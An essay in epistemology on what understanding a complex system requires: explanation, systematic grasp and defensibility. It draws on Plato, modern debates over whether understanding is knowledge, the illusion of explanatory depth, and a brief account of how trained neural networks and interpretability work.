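# What it takes to understand a complex system: explanation, systematic grasp, defensibility, and the case of AI models

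## The three-part account and the terms it uses

Epistemology, the branch of philosophy that deals with knowledge, and the philosophy of science both study understanding. People say they understand machines, wars, proofs and one another, and it is not obvious what these cases have in common. On one account, a person understands a complex system when, beyond knowing facts about it, she can explain it comprehensively, grasps how its parts relate within the whole, and can defend her view against criticism.

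A sales assistant who has memorized the specification of a household refrigerator can correctly say that a compressor sits at the bottom, coils run up the back, a thermostat controls the temperature and the refrigerant is isobutane. A repair technician may remember fewer of these facts, but she can explain how they are connected. The compressor squeezes the refrigerant vapour, which heats it. The hot vapour gives up its heat to the kitchen through the coils and turns to liquid. The liquid passes through a narrow tube into a region of low pressure, where it boils, drawing heat out of the food compartment. If a customer asks whether leaving the refrigerator door open would cool the kitchen, the assistant can answer only if the specification covers it. The technician can work out that the kitchen would get warmer, because the machine would only move heat from one part of the room to another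 while its motor added more.

In this account, a comprehensive explanation answers why and how questions about a system and covers its behaviour broadly, including what would happen under changed conditions. Changed conditions matter because someone who had only memorised what the system does could hardly have memorised its behaviour in every other situation. An explanation of why a refrigerator hums, and nothing else, covers very little of the refrigerator's behaviour. One way to examine a claim to understand a system is therefore to ask what the explanation covers.

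Systematic grasp is seeing how the parts of a system or subject depend on one another and together produce the whole. Wide coverage does not guarantee it. A trainee might learn a fault table that matches dusty coils with poor cooling, a refrigerant leak with a motor that never stops, and a worn door seal with a motor that starts too often. Even if the table is correct and covers all the common faults, the trainee may not see that each fault disturbs the same circulation of heat. Whether an explanation connects the parts is therefore a separate question from how much it covers.

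Defensibility is the ability to answer objections, rival explanations and evidence that seems to contradict one's explanation, using reasons of one's own. A sceptical customer feels that the coils are hot and concludes that the machine makes heat, so it cannot be what cools the milk. The technician can reply that the coils are hot because the heat from the milk leaves the machine there. If she could only cite the manual, she would not be giving reasons of her own. Philosophers dispute whether someone who cannot answer objections must lack understanding or may only lack skill in argument.

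Philosophers also disagree about what the connections between parts are. *Understanding* (2021), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes two positions, using a distinction from Jaegwon Kim. An explanatory internalist holds that a person who understands why a metal bar rusted grasps a relation among statements, in which a statement about the rust follows from statements about the moisture in the air and the bar's composition, together with a law that links them. An explanatory externalist holds that she grasps a relation in the world between the moisture, the metal and the rust. The choice matters for complex systems because a set of beliefs can be coherent and wrong. For example, someone might think that a refrigerator makes a substance called cold and pumps it through a tube into the food compartment. These beliefs support one another, but they are false. For systematic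 grasp to be a grasp of the system, the parts have to depend on one another in the machine as well as in the person's account of it.

Externalists often describe these worldly connections as dependence relations, the most familiar being causation. On a variant of this idea, a person grasps a range of possibilities. The encyclopedia quotes Robert Nozick's suggestion that explanation shows a thing's actual connections, while understanding shows the connections it would have to things that did not happen. The technician's answer about the open door fits this description, since she may never have seen anyone try it.

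### The dialectician in *Republic* VII

The classical text closest to the three-part account is Book VII of Plato's *Republic*, in which Socrates describes the education of the philosophers who will rule an ideal city. They study arithmetic, plane and solid geometry, astronomy and harmonics, and then dialectic, a discipline of question and answer that aims to find out what each thing is.

In Suzanne's (2026) very literal translation of 534b, in *Definition of Dialektikè*, Socrates calls a dialectician anyone who grasps the *logos*, or account, of what each thing is. Someone who cannot give this account to himself and to others lacks intelligence about the thing "to that extent", which makes the requirement a matter of degree.

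Socrates then applies the same requirement to the good. At 534c he says that a person must be able to separate the good from everything else, and that his account must survive every attempt to refute it, as if in a battle. *The Platonic conception of intellectual virtues* (Kotsonis, 2019) quotes a more readable translation, in which the person must "defend it against all comers". The defence must also be based on what the good is and not on opinion, so winning the argument is not enough. A person who fails grasps only an image of the good, as a dreamer does. Earlier, at 533c, Socrates makes a related complaint about the geometers, who leave their starting assumptions unexamined and can give no account of them. Their conclusions agree with their premises, he says, but that agreement cannot become knowledge if nobody knows the premises.

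Socrates introduces the demand for a view of the whole at 531d, where he says the mathematical studies are worth the labour only if the student works out how they are related and why they belong together. At 537c he makes the ability to see subjects together the test of whether someone is by nature a dialectician. Kotsonis finds the same idea in another of Plato's dialogues, the *Theaetetus*, where knowledge of the alphabet serves as a model. To know letters is to know which of them combine, so nobody can know one letter alone.

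Plato's demands closely but imperfectly match those of the modern three-part account. He asks for an account of each thing, a defence of the account of the good in particular, and a combined view of whole branches of learning. In the three-part account, all three demands apply to a single system.

### *Episteme* as understanding

Plato's word for what the dialectician has is *episteme*, which translators have usually rendered as "knowledge". The Stanford Encyclopedia credits Julius Moravcsik, Myles Burnyeat and Julia Annas with influential early arguments, published between 1979 and 1981, that "understanding" is the better word. The case is that knowledge, as philosophers now conceive it, can be easy to acquire and can come in isolated pieces, whereas understanding is usually harder to acquire and concerns how things are connected. A person can learn that it is raining by opening her eyes,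 without knowing why it is raining, what rain is, or when it will stop. Annas observes that in Plato the person with *episteme* has a systematic understanding, not merely a collection of truths. Jonathan Lear makes a similar claim about Aristotle, for whom having *episteme* of a thing includes grasping its cause.

Kotsonis adds a case from Book X of the *Republic* (601b–602a). The craftsman who makes a bridle has correct beliefs about what a good one is like, because the horseman has told him. Only the horseman, who uses the bridle, has *episteme* of it. On Kotsonis's reading, the maker knows how to make the bridle but not why it must be made that way.

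The Greek vocabulary gives less support to "understanding" as a translation of *episteme* in Plato than in Aristotle. Burnyeat, in *Episteme*, draws on a 1963 study in which the linguist John Lyons classified every occurrence of Plato's verbs and nouns for knowing. The noun *episteme* is Plato's most general word for knowledge. The related verb, *epistasthai*, has a narrower use. It standardly expresses mastery of a whole body of knowledge, and Lyons found only seven places in Plato where it introduces a clause reporting a single fact, against 277 for the general verb *eidenai*. Burnyeat describes his own advocacy of "understanding" as a proposal about Aristotle, and gives a rough definition of the Aristotelian verb: a person understands that *p* if and only if, for some *q* from a carefully defined class, she knows that *p* because *q*. For Plato, the argument for "understanding" has to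 rest mainly on what he says the dialectician can do.

Other scholars keep the traditional word, "knowledge". Fine's *Knowledge and belief in Republic v-vii* takes from Plato's *Meno* (98a) the formula that knowledge is true belief bound by an explanatory account. Wedgwood's *Plato's Theory of Knowledge* also uses "knowledge" throughout, and holds that for Plato it always requires at least some grasp of why the known truth is true. The disagreement over the English word is therefore narrower than it looks, because on both translations a person who can only report the fact does not have what Plato is describing.

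Plato's ideal is far more demanding than ordinary understanding. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example of the ordinary kind, someone understands why a cup of coffee spilled once she connects the spill with her knee jostling the table, and she needs no first principles to do so. Wolfsdorf (2020) argues in *Plato's Conception of Knowledge* that a fully adequate explanation in Plato's sense must refer to the Form of the Good, the highest of the eternal and unchanging realities that Plato calls Forms. The explanation must therefore show what the thing being explained is good for. On Wedgwood's reading, knowledge in the strict sense concerns only necessary truths and does not depend on the senses, and perhaps no further evidence could rationally undermine it. On this reading, the highest level of knowledge takes in the entire system of such truths at once, and perhaps no human being has reached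 it.

By that standard nobody understands a refrigerator, or any other machine that might have been built differently. The kind of demand Plato makes still applies to ordinary systems, but at a much lower level. Wedgwood's reading also supports this, because it allows for many levels below the top. In the *Meno*, an untutored slave, prompted by questions and diagrams, works out that the square on the diagonal of a given square has twice its area. He has grasped a small fragment of the system, and according to Wedgwood he already has a rudimentary kind of knowledge.

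### Modern accounts

Epistemologists later turned from these ideas to single pieces of knowledge, such as knowing that one is sitting in front of a fire. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests two possible causes, ancient scepticism and the European wars of religion in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, which made it urgent to tell good claims to knowledge from bad ones. Interest in understanding revived at the end of the twentieth century. Catherine Elgin argued that science and art often aim at understanding more than at knowledge. Linda Zagzebski argued that a theory of intellectual excellence should cover more than knowledge, and Jonathan Kvanvig argued that understanding has a value that knowledge lacks.

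Modern accounts usually emphasize one or two of the three parts. Kvanvig and Wayne Riggs, both of whom Kotsonis quotes, stress the relation of parts to whole. Kvanvig requires a grasp of the explanatory, logical or probabilistic relations between the elements in a body of information, and Riggs requires an appreciation of the role each part plays in the whole. Grimm (2005), in *Understanding as an Epistemic Goal*, complains that writers who talk of "seeing" or "grasping" how things fit together usually leave the reader to imagine what the seeing involves. One way to clarify this is to look at what the person can do. Grimm (2006), in *Is Understanding a Species of Knowledge*, accepts that being able to explain what one's understanding consists in is typical of people who understand, and seems to be a hallmark of understanding. None of these formulations includes defence against critics, which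 is as prominent in Plato as the other parts.

### Kinds of understanding, and the feeling of it

The verb "understand" takes several kinds of object, and whether someone has one kind of understanding does not determine whether they have another. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* distinguishes propositional understanding, understanding why, and objectual understanding. Propositional understanding, such as understanding that the meeting has moved to Tuesday, differs little from knowledge. Understanding why is grasping the reason for or cause of a particular fact or event. Objectual understanding, also called subject-matter understanding, is understanding a whole topic or system. Kvanvig's examples are the presidency and politics. Stephen Grimm, in a 2011 work quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia, suggests that the thing understood in such cases is a system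 or structure whose parts depend on one another.

A person can understand why something happened without understanding the subject matter, and vice versa. A child who left the refrigerator door ajar overnight may understand why the milk went sour without understanding refrigerators. A technician who understands refrigerators may not know why this milk went sour if nobody tells her about the door. The three-part account describes subject-matter understanding, though particular explanations are part of the evidence for such understanding. The account also gets harder to satisfy as the subject grows. J. Adam Carter and Emma Gordon point out, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia quotes, that a wider subject has more propositions to believe and more relations among them to grasp.

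A person can also feel that she understands something when she does not. This made philosophers of science wary of the concept of understanding for much of the twentieth century. Carl Hempel, who did more than most to make explanation a respectable topic in the field, distinguished it from understanding, which people in his day tended to think of as a sense of familiarity. He observed that an answer may resolve someone's perplexity and still be inadequate for science, which needs objectively testable claims. Conspiracy theories, for example, are poor explanations that give some people a strong sense of understanding.

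Michael Friedman replied in 1974 that a psychological element does not make a state merely subjective. Knowledge involves belief, which is psychological, yet few people conclude that what someone knows is up to them. Kim argued for a closer tie between explanation and understanding, because people want explanations in order to understand. Understanding remained suspect until Henk de Regt distinguished the feeling of understanding from genuine understanding and argued that the feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient. A conspiracy theorist has the feeling without the understanding. After long practice, a technician may diagnose a fault correctly and be able to say why, yet feel nothing in particular while she does it.

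De Regt's distinction makes it important that other people can check a claim to understand, and the three questions let them do so. An examiner can ask about conditions the explanation has not yet addressed, ask what would happen to one part if another changed, and raise an objection. She does not have to treat the speaker's confidence as evidence.

### Trained models

A trained model is a neural network whose numerical weights were set by an automatic process called training. The network turns an input, such as a piece of text, into numbers and passes them through a series of layers. A typical layer multiplies the incoming numbers by weights, adds up the products and applies a simple fixed operation, such as replacing every negative sum with zero. The last layer produces the output, for example a probability for each possible next piece of text. Training usually starts from random weights.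 A program compares the network's output with the desired output over a very large number of examples, calculates which small change to each weight would reduce the error, and makes the change. Engineers choose the layout of the network, the examples and the measure of error, but they do not decide what any single weight is for. A large language model has billions of weights, and anyone with the finished file can read them all. But a weight of 0.37 only fixes how strongly one number feeds into another. Its effect on the output depends on the input and a great many other weights, and the same weight may take part in answers about cookery and about tax law. Running the model shows what it does with a given input, but not why. Like the sales assistant with his specification, a person who has read all the weights therefore has complete and exact facts but still cannot say how they produce the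 behaviour.

Mechanistic interpretability tries to supply the missing connections by explaining a trained model's behaviour through the computations inside it. Researchers call a pattern of internal activity a feature when they take it to stand for something, such as a place name or a programming error. A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation. To test whether a component does what they think it does, researchers use an intervention, which means changing or removing the component and observing the effect on the model's behaviour. Removing a component is called ablation, or lesioning, a term borrowed from neuroscience.

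Researchers sometimes build a simpler model, called a surrogate model, to imitate the original and study that instead. John Greco's distinction between the object of understanding and its vehicle, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia, helps show the risk. The vehicle is the representation through which a person understands the object. For example, a map of Midtown Manhattan is a vehicle for understanding the street layout, and even someone who studies it carefully learns about the streets only as far as the map is accurate. For a surrogate model, the corresponding requirement is faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what the original model computes. An explanation drawn from a surrogate can cover a great deal, connect its parts well and satisfy every reader, yet still describe a computation that the original model does not perform.

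## The house fire and the Comanche history: how understanding differs from knowledge

The sales assistant who memorized a refrigerator's specification knows many facts about it but understands little of how it works. He may simply know too few facts, or the wrong ones, so his case does not show that understanding is something other than knowledge. Reductionism is the view that understanding is a kind of knowledge. Hannon, in *Recent Work in the Epistemology of Understanding*, describes it as the dominant view in the philosophy of science and a popular one in epistemology. Peter Lipton, whom Grimm quotes, held that a person who understands an event simply knows more than one who does not, because she also knows what caused it.

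Opponents of reductionism, the view that understanding is a kind of knowledge, rely heavily on two thought experiments. Duncan Pritchard describes a child who seems to know why his house burned down without understanding why. Jonathan Kvanvig describes a reader who seems to understand a piece of Comanche history without knowing it. The child's case is weaker evidence against reductionism because all understanding could be knowledge even if much knowledge falls short of understanding, just as all squares are rectangles although many rectangles are not squares. Only a case like the reader's, if it is genuine, could show that understanding is not a kind of knowledge.

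### A child who knows why the house burned

A house burns down because of faulty wiring. The father understands why, and he tells his young son when the boy asks. The boy's belief is true and comes from a reliable informant, so Pritchard says the boy knows that faulty wiring burned the house down, and so knows why it burned down. But the boy has no idea how faulty wiring could start a fire, so Pritchard concludes that the boy does not understand why the house burned down.

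The father understands more about the fire than he told the boy. A loose connection resists the current and heats up, and the heat can ignite nearby insulation or timber. Someone who sees this can work out that the house would have been safe with the power switched off, and that a large electric heater on the same circuit would have made a fire more likely by drawing more current through the loose connection. The boy can repeat the cause but cannot work out either of these things. Grimm, borrowing from James Woodward, suggests that grasping is the ability to answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different.

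Grimm had used a similar example in 2006. He imagines that all the gauges in his 1991 Volkswagen stop working and that a mechanic blames a bad ignition switch. Grimm has excellent reason to believe the mechanic, but he does not see how a switch could affect a speedometer. A reviewer of his paper objected that he would still understand something, namely that the gauges would have worked if the switch had. Grimm has some sympathy with the objection. He replies that a person who could not draw even that conclusion would only be mouthing the words "because of the switch". By this reasoning, the boy probably understands the fire very slightly, and he differs from his father in degree.

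Opponents of reductionism conclude from such cases that a trusted person can pass on knowledge in one sentence, but that understanding usually requires the hearer to do some work. In Grimm's example, a pupil accepts on his teacher's word that a certain proof explains a theorem, and that the key step is that one element is divisible by another. However many such statements he accepts, he may still not see how the theorem depends on them. Alison Hills, whom Hannon quotes, gives a moral example. A child learns from her parents that giving to charity is right because we owe help to the very needy, but she cannot yet judge a case in which the sacrifice is greater or the need less pressing.

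Talking can still help someone understand. The father could explain how a loose wire heats up, and an older child would follow him. Hannon, drawing on a list by Le Bihan, claims only that testimony alone does not easily transmit understanding.

### How reductionists answer the child's case

Grimm points out that testimony cannot pass on some kinds of knowledge either. A person who accepts that 2 + 2 = 4 because a reliable authority tells her so knows that it is true, but she does not know it *a priori*. That requires her to see that it is true by thinking it through herself, without relying on observation or anyone's report. *A priori* knowledge still counts as knowledge, and Grimm suggests that understanding may likewise be knowledge in which the person both accepts a claim and grasps what makes it so.

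In later work, which Hannon summarizes, Grimm goes further and denies that the boy knows why the house burned down. He also proposes that understanding is a non-propositional knowledge of causes, which would not consist in accepting statements, just as knowing how to ride a bicycle does not seem to. Pritchard (2014), in *Knowledge and understanding*, rejects this proposal. He treats understanding as a cognitive achievement and holds that a person can have the knowledge without the achievement, or the achievement without the knowledge.

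Paulina Sliwa takes a simpler view in *Understanding and Knowing* (2015), arguing that knowing is both necessary and sufficient for understanding. Palmira, who opposes her in *Defending Nonreductionism About Understanding*, reports Sliwa's definition as saying that a person understands why something is so if and only if she has enough knowledge of why it is so. On this definition, the boy knows something about why the house burned, but not enough to understand why it did.

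Khalifa's *Understanding, Explanation, and Scientific Knowledge* also treats understanding as a matter of degree, on a scale from minimal to ideal. He calls the set of correct explanations of an event, together with the relations between them, its explanatory nexus. Other things being equal, a person who grasps more of the nexus understands the event better. How much she must grasp to count as understanding it depends on the context. Khalifa remarks that he understands why his car moves by the standards of the road, where he only has to press the pedal, but not by the standards of the repair shop. The father's answer gives the boy one item in the nexus of the fire. Oxygen is another, though it rarely gives the best explanation of a fire, since it is also present where nothing burns. If neighbours only want to know whether someone started the fire deliberately, the father's answer may be enough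 for them to say that the boy understands why the house burned, but electricians would expect him to know more.

Each of these answers has a drawback. Denying that the boy knows why his house burned down conflicts with a natural way of speaking. If a teacher wondered why the family had moved, a classmate could sensibly tell her to ask the boy, because he knows. Sliwa's definition preserves that way of speaking but leaves open what knowledge the boy lacks. If he lacks further facts that he could accept on trust, then Grimm's theorem counts against the definition, although Grimm is himself a reductionist. If the missing knowledge includes seeing for himself how current, heat and timber are connected, then the two sides agree about what the boy lacks and disagree only about whether to call it knowledge.

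### Gettier luck

The reader's case involves a particular kind of luck. Philosophers long took knowledge to be justified true belief, meaning that a person knows something if she believes it, it is true, and she has good reason to believe it. In 1963 Edmund Gettier described people who met all three conditions and still did not seem to know. In a standard example of this kind, a woman reads two o'clock from a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. Her belief is true, and people normally have good reason to trust a clock, but she does not know the time because she is right only by luck.

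Kvanvig imagines someone reading a history of the Comanches, who dominated the southern plains of North America from the seventeenth to the nineteenth centuries. She learns, for example, that they dominated partly because of their superior horsemanship, and she sees how the parts of the story fit together. Everything in the book is true, but she could easily have ended up with false beliefs. Kvanvig thinks that this luck prevents her from knowing why the Comanches dominated, but that she still understands why they did. In his view, once a person's beliefs are true, understanding depends on whether she sees how they fit together, not on how she acquired them.

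He supports this with an observation about how we talk. We could properly say that the reader is lucky to understand the Comanches, but we would not say that she is lucky to have the knowledge she has, because luck of this sort rules out knowledge.

### A careful book and an invented one

Kvanvig's description leaves unclear where the luck enters. A joker might have written the book without doing any research and happened to get everything right. Or a careful scholar might have written it, while almost every other book available to the reader is full of errors. In his chapter for *The Routledge Companion to Epistemology*, Grimm reports that Pritchard treats these versions differently.

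What Pritchard calls Gettier-style luck comes between a belief and the fact. For example, someone mistakes a dog for a sheep and concludes that there is a sheep in the field, and there happens to be one hidden from view. Environmental luck comes from the surroundings. A driver looks at a real barn and believes it is a barn, in a district where most of the apparent barns are painted fronts. Nothing comes between her and the barn, but she could easily have been looking at a fake. Pritchard holds that both kinds of luck destroy knowledge, but only Gettier-style luck destroys understanding. He would therefore credit the reader of the scholar's book with understanding, but not the reader of the joker's.

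Grimm denies that the reader has understanding without knowledge in either version. In one, the author looks at a single society, concludes that barter economies make people competitive and cunning, and uses this to explain the Comanches' success in battle. Even if the explanation is correct, this author does not understand why the Comanches dominated the plains, and Grimm finds it hard to see how a reader could get from the book an understanding that its author lacked. In the other, the author invents plain facts and offers no explanations. A reader who links the facts herself has achieved something, but Grimm thinks her connection to the real Comanches is too accidental to count as understanding them.

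Grimm borrows an example from John Hawthorne to consider a carefully written book surrounded by inaccurate ones. Six children each pick a book at random and learn from it what the capital of Austria is. Only one book is right. When people are asked which child knows the capital, they choose the one whose book said Vienna, even though he picked it by luck. So environmental luck does not always destroy knowledge. Grimm then changes the example so that a person has already read and believed twenty books of falsehoods on other subjects. We become reluctant to say he knows what he reads in the one accurate book, and Grimm thinks we become equally reluctant to say he understands it.

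| The reader's book | Kvanvig | Pritchard | Grimm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful book, most others wrong | Understands but does not know | Understands but does not know | Both or neither, depending on the details |
| Invented book that happens to be right | Understands but does not know | Neither | Neither |

### What people say about lucky cases

Psychologists and philosophers have tested some of these cases on members of the public. In one of Grimm's examples, a blacksmith likes to heat his anvil until a chestnut on it explodes, and to time his hammer so that it touches the nut at that instant. One day he forgets to heat the anvil, and the hammer itself shatters the nut. Becky, a passer-by, concludes that the hammer did it. She is right, but on any other day she would have been wrong, and Grimm thinks she neither knows nor understands why the nut shattered.

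Wilkenfeld, Plunkett and Lombrozo adapted this story for a 2018 experiment that Hannon describes. Each participant read one of four versions. Becky's belief was true in the ordinary way in the first, false in the second, and true in the third only because the blacksmith's timing was off that day. In the fourth, she had swallowed a hallucinogenic plant, and her hallucinations happened to match what was in front of her. Some participants then judged whether Becky knew why the chestnut exploded, and others judged whether she understood why. The researchers found no significant difference between the ratings of knowledge and understanding in any version.

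This supports Grimm's claim that the two judgments move together, but not his verdict on Becky. The researchers concluded that luck had only a minimal effect on either judgment, so participants were more generous to her than he is. In a 2014 study that Hannon also reports, Colaço and colleagues found that ordinary people are willing to say the driver among the fake barns knows she is looking at a barn. Professional philosophers disagree about that case as well.

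These results weaken one version of the argument from the reader more than the other. If the book is careful and only the surroundings are bad, many people will say that she understands, but many will also say that she knows. If the book is an invention, it is more plausible that she does not know, but even Pritchard denies that she understands. The anti-reductionist needs a version in which it is clear both that she understands and that she does not know, and no version of the Comanche case clearly provides that.

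Ordinary language suggests the same thing. Sliwa observes that "I understand why it happened, but I don't know why it happened" sounds wrong. Hills agrees that it does, but thinks we should explain the impression away. Her own linguistic evidence is that French, German, Russian and several other languages have separate verbs for knowing and understanding. That evidence is weak, because a language can have separate words for a kind of thing and for the larger class it belongs to, as English does for "oak" and "tree".

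A reductionist could also grant Kvanvig everything he says about the reader. In the *Routledge* chapter, Grimm notes that we say a man knows how to fix a computer as long as he has the ability, even if we later learn that he picked it up by luck. If understanding resembles know-how, it too can be acquired by luck and still be a kind of knowledge. This defence differs from Grimm's 2006 argument that luck threatens understanding and knowledge alike, and it has drawbacks. It implies that some kinds of knowledge are compatible with luck and others are not, and it leaves Kvanvig's contrast between understanding and propositional knowledge in place.

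### Isolated facts and degrees of understanding

A person can know one fact and very little connected with it, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's rain example. The boy's knowledge of the fire is almost as isolated. Catherine Elgin contrasts understanding that the Comanches dominated the southern plains with understanding the power relations among the tribes there. She argues that the first is hard to distinguish from knowing a fact, while the second involves a body of information.

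But we also use the word "know" for knowledge of connected things. Grimm notes that we can say someone knows a lot about Congress but does not really know Congress. We mean that he has collected facts without learning how the parts of the institution depend on one another. Understanding a single event also involves some structure, since understanding why a cup of coffee spilled means seeing what made the difference between its spilling and its staying upright. The contrast between isolated and connected things therefore distinguishes understanding from knowledge of single facts, but not from all knowledge.

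Khalifa shows that a person can have several correct explanations without knowing how they fit together. Suppose that mice and faulty wiring both help to explain a fire. The mice may have caused the fault by gnawing the wires, or they may have built a dry nest that caught fire when the wires failed for some other reason. A person who knows that both contributed but not which of these happened understands the fire less well than a person who knows. A reductionist will add that how the causes combined is one more thing to know. Khalifa also argues that an account of understanding why already captures everything philosophically important about understanding a subject. If he is right, a person only has to grasp explanations and the relations between them to understand a system, and this is not a separate state from understanding why.

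The argument that understanding comes in degrees and knowledge does not is also less decisive than it looks. In Khalifa's example, an atmospheric physicist and her first-year student both understand why the sky is blue, but the physicist understands it much better. Kvanvig and Hills hold that propositional knowledge does not come in degrees, so the boy either knows that faulty wiring caused the fire or he does not. Stephen Hetherington disagrees. Berit Brogaard and Amber Riaz make the narrower claim that knowing *why* comes in degrees, which is all a reductionist needs. The boy, his father and an electrical engineer could then know progressively more about why the house burned.

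### Whether understanding requires truth

Philosophers call a state factive if it requires truth. Knowledge is factive, since nobody can know that the Titanic sank in 1912 unless it did. Most writers think that understanding why an event happened is also factive. In Pritchard's version of the house fire, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person who thinks an arsonist burned his house down does not understand why it burned if the cause was faulty wiring.

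Grimm gives a parallel case in which a man finds his refrigerator warm inside with its light off, notices that the cord is unplugged, and thinks he understands why the machine stopped. In fact a short circuit stopped it, and someone then pulled the plug for fear of fire. The man does not understand why it stopped, although everything seems clear to him. Grimm uses this example against Linda Zagzebski, who holds that nobody can understand something without being aware of understanding it. A defender of Zagzebski might say that the man at least understands that refrigerators need electricity. Grimm replies that this is also a claim about the world, and a feeling of clarity cannot guarantee that it is true.

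It is harder to say how much truth is required for understanding a whole subject. If every belief had to be true, an expert who was wrong about one minor detail would not understand her subject. If no belief had to be true, two people could understand a subject equally well while disagreeing about everything in it. It would also be hard to make sense of a student who said after a bad grade that she had only thought she understood the course. Kvanvig holds that a person can understand a subject despite some false beliefs about peripheral matters, but her central beliefs must be true.

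Elgin thinks that even this is too strict, because scientists rely on what she calls felicitous falsehoods. One of her examples is the ideal gas. Under Boyle's law, halving the volume of a gas at constant temperature doubles its pressure. Physicists explain this by describing the gas as molecules that take up no space and do not attract one another. In half the space, the molecules strike each part of the walls twice as often. Real molecules do take up space and attract one another, but the model works well when the gas is thin enough for this to make little difference. Elgin concludes that physicists understand real gases partly through a false model.

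Defenders of a truth requirement answer that physicists do not believe the model. Pritchard points out that a person can use an idealization without having any false beliefs, because she can accept it as an idealization. The *Internet Encyclopedia* adds that a scientist who took the ideal gas for a real one would have a defective understanding of gases. Hannon distinguishes the route to understanding from what a person ends up understanding. The model is the route, and what the physicist understands, the behaviour of actual gases, still has to be as she takes it to be, at least approximately. He regards idealizations as valuable mainly because human minds could not cope with the full truth. (The same dispute arises over simplified explanations of large language models.)

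This reply works much better for the gas than for Elgin's historical example. Copernicus held that the Earth travels around the sun in a circle, and nothing in Elgin's example suggests that he meant the circle as a convenient fiction. Kepler later replaced it with an ellipse. Copernicus was wrong on a central point, yet he understood the motion of the planets better than Ptolemy's followers did. Elgin makes a similar point about a second-grader who believes that humans descended from apes. Humans and the other great apes actually share an ancestor that was not strictly an ape, but the child is closer to understanding evolution than someone who denies that humans evolved.

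The other side's best answer is that both of them grasped something true, or nearly true. The Earth does go round the sun, roughly speaking, and humans and apes are related. But anyone who gives that answer has to accept that understanding can survive a central error if the whole is close enough to the truth. Knowledge is less flexible, since Copernicus did not approximately know that the Earth's orbit is a circle. A reductionist has to reduce Copernicus's understanding to the true claims he knew, and it is not obvious that his grasp of the planetary system divides so neatly. This is a harder problem for reductionism than the Comanche case.

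The dispute doesn't affect the boy or the reader, because everything they believe is true. So the difference between them must be something other than truth.

### Putting the three questions to the child and the reader

The boy can explain only why the house burned down. If someone asks whether it would have burned with the power off, or why the lights had worked until that evening, he has to guess. The reader can explain why the Comanches became powerful, what their horsemanship contributed, and what would probably have happened without it. She also sees how the parts of the history depend on one another, while the boy has almost no facts about the fire to connect.

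The boy and the reader differ less clearly in how well they can defend their beliefs. If a neighbour insists that an arsonist set the fire, the boy can reply only that his father told him otherwise. That is a good reason to believe that faulty wiring caused the fire, but it does not help him explain how. The reader can answer a rival explanation of Comanche power with facts from her book. But she would struggle to answer a critic who cited ten other histories that contradict hers, because she has no independent reason to trust the one she picked up.

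Hills would say that she still understands even then. In one of Hills's examples, a student concludes from a good history book that Napoleon was a great general. A teacher she trusts tells her, out of irrational dislike, that he was not, and she ignores the teacher. Hills thinks the student still understands Napoleon's greatness, although she no longer knows that he was great. Hannon doubts that a person can understand something while ignoring a source she has every reason to trust. Christoph Baumberger and Georg Brun would agree with him at least in part, since they hold that understanding a subject requires a theory of it that is justified for the person who has it.

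Systematic grasp is the part of the account that separates understanding from knowledge, as we can see by giving the boy each part separately. Suppose he memorizes an electrician's long report, with answers to every common question about the fire. He can then recite a wide-ranging explanation, but he does not understand the fire if he cannot see how the statements in it are connected. Suppose instead that he learns the investigators' evidence against arson. He can then defend his answer well against the neighbour without any idea of how a wire starts a fire. He understands why the house burned once he sees that the current heats the loose connection and that the heat ignites the timber, even if he knows fewer facts than the report contains and argues badly.

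Understanding therefore differs from knowledge of facts that a person has merely accepted mainly in systematic grasp and in the ability to say what would happen under changed conditions, which depends on that grasp. Grimm holds that the grasp is itself a further kind of knowledge. The three-part account leaves this open, because none of its parts concerns how a person came by her grasp.

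## Zips, locks and toilets: whether understanding requires a full explanation

Most people who use a zip every day would say they understand how it works. An obvious way to check is to ask them to explain it, and the three-part account makes a comprehensive explanation part of understanding. One reason to doubt this requirement is that some people seem to understand things they cannot explain. Another is that nobody can explain everything about even a zip, so it is unclear how much explanation is enough.

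### What happens when people try to explain

In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil, psychologists at Yale University, published twelve studies of how well people judge their own understanding. They began with graduate students at Yale and later tested undergraduates there and at a less selective university. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, a later study of why some people misjudge more than others, the researchers first taught participants to rate their understanding from 1 to 7, using examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. Project Syndicate's *Is Ignorance Bliss?* describes a 7 as something like a perfectly detailed mental blueprint and a 1 as little more than a vague image.

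Participants then rated how well they understood 48 items, including a zip and a can opener. They wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, showing how each step caused the next. After that they answered a diagnostic question, which they could get right only if they understood the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. They also rated their understanding again. In the version that *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth* describes, they give this new rating immediately after writing each explanation, so that researchers can see how the attempt alone affects it.

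Participants rated their understanding lower after trying to explain the items than before. Rozenblit and Keil called the earlier overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth. Writing an explanation presumably hadn't reduced anyone's understanding, so the participants must have noticed existing gaps.

Most people know that pressing a toilet's lever empties the bowl and that the tank then refills. In a common design, the lever lifts a valve, and water rushes from the tank into the bowl. The water rises over a bend in the outlet pipe and fills it, and the water falling down the far side pulls the rest after it until air gets in. Meanwhile, a float in the tank drops with the water level and opens the water supply, then shuts it off when the float rises again. Someone who has flushed toilets all her life may discover only when she starts writing an explanation that she knows nothing about how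 pressing the lever empties the bowl.

Mills and Keil (2004) found the same illusion in schoolchildren who judged their understanding of devices. Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees*, found it in three studies with 607 participants in total. Feeling powerful made little difference, though the researchers had expected it to make people more prone to the illusion. Lawson (2006) tested people's knowledge more directly by asking them to draw the parts of a bicycle. Some drew a chain around both wheels, which would make the bicycle impossible to steer.

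### Why facts and stories are easier to judge

People overrate their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of film plots or of facts such as national capitals. Rozenblit and Keil found no comparable drop in people's ratings of their own knowledge for procedures, such as cooking pasta.

A person can test her knowledge of a capital in a second, because the name either comes to mind or does not. She has probably cooked pasta and told friends about films, so she has some idea of how well she does these things, but few people ever have to explain how a zip works. Someone who cannot remember a film's ending also knows that something is missing. An explanation of a zip has no natural end, so "the slider joins the teeth" sounds complete until someone asks how it joins them.

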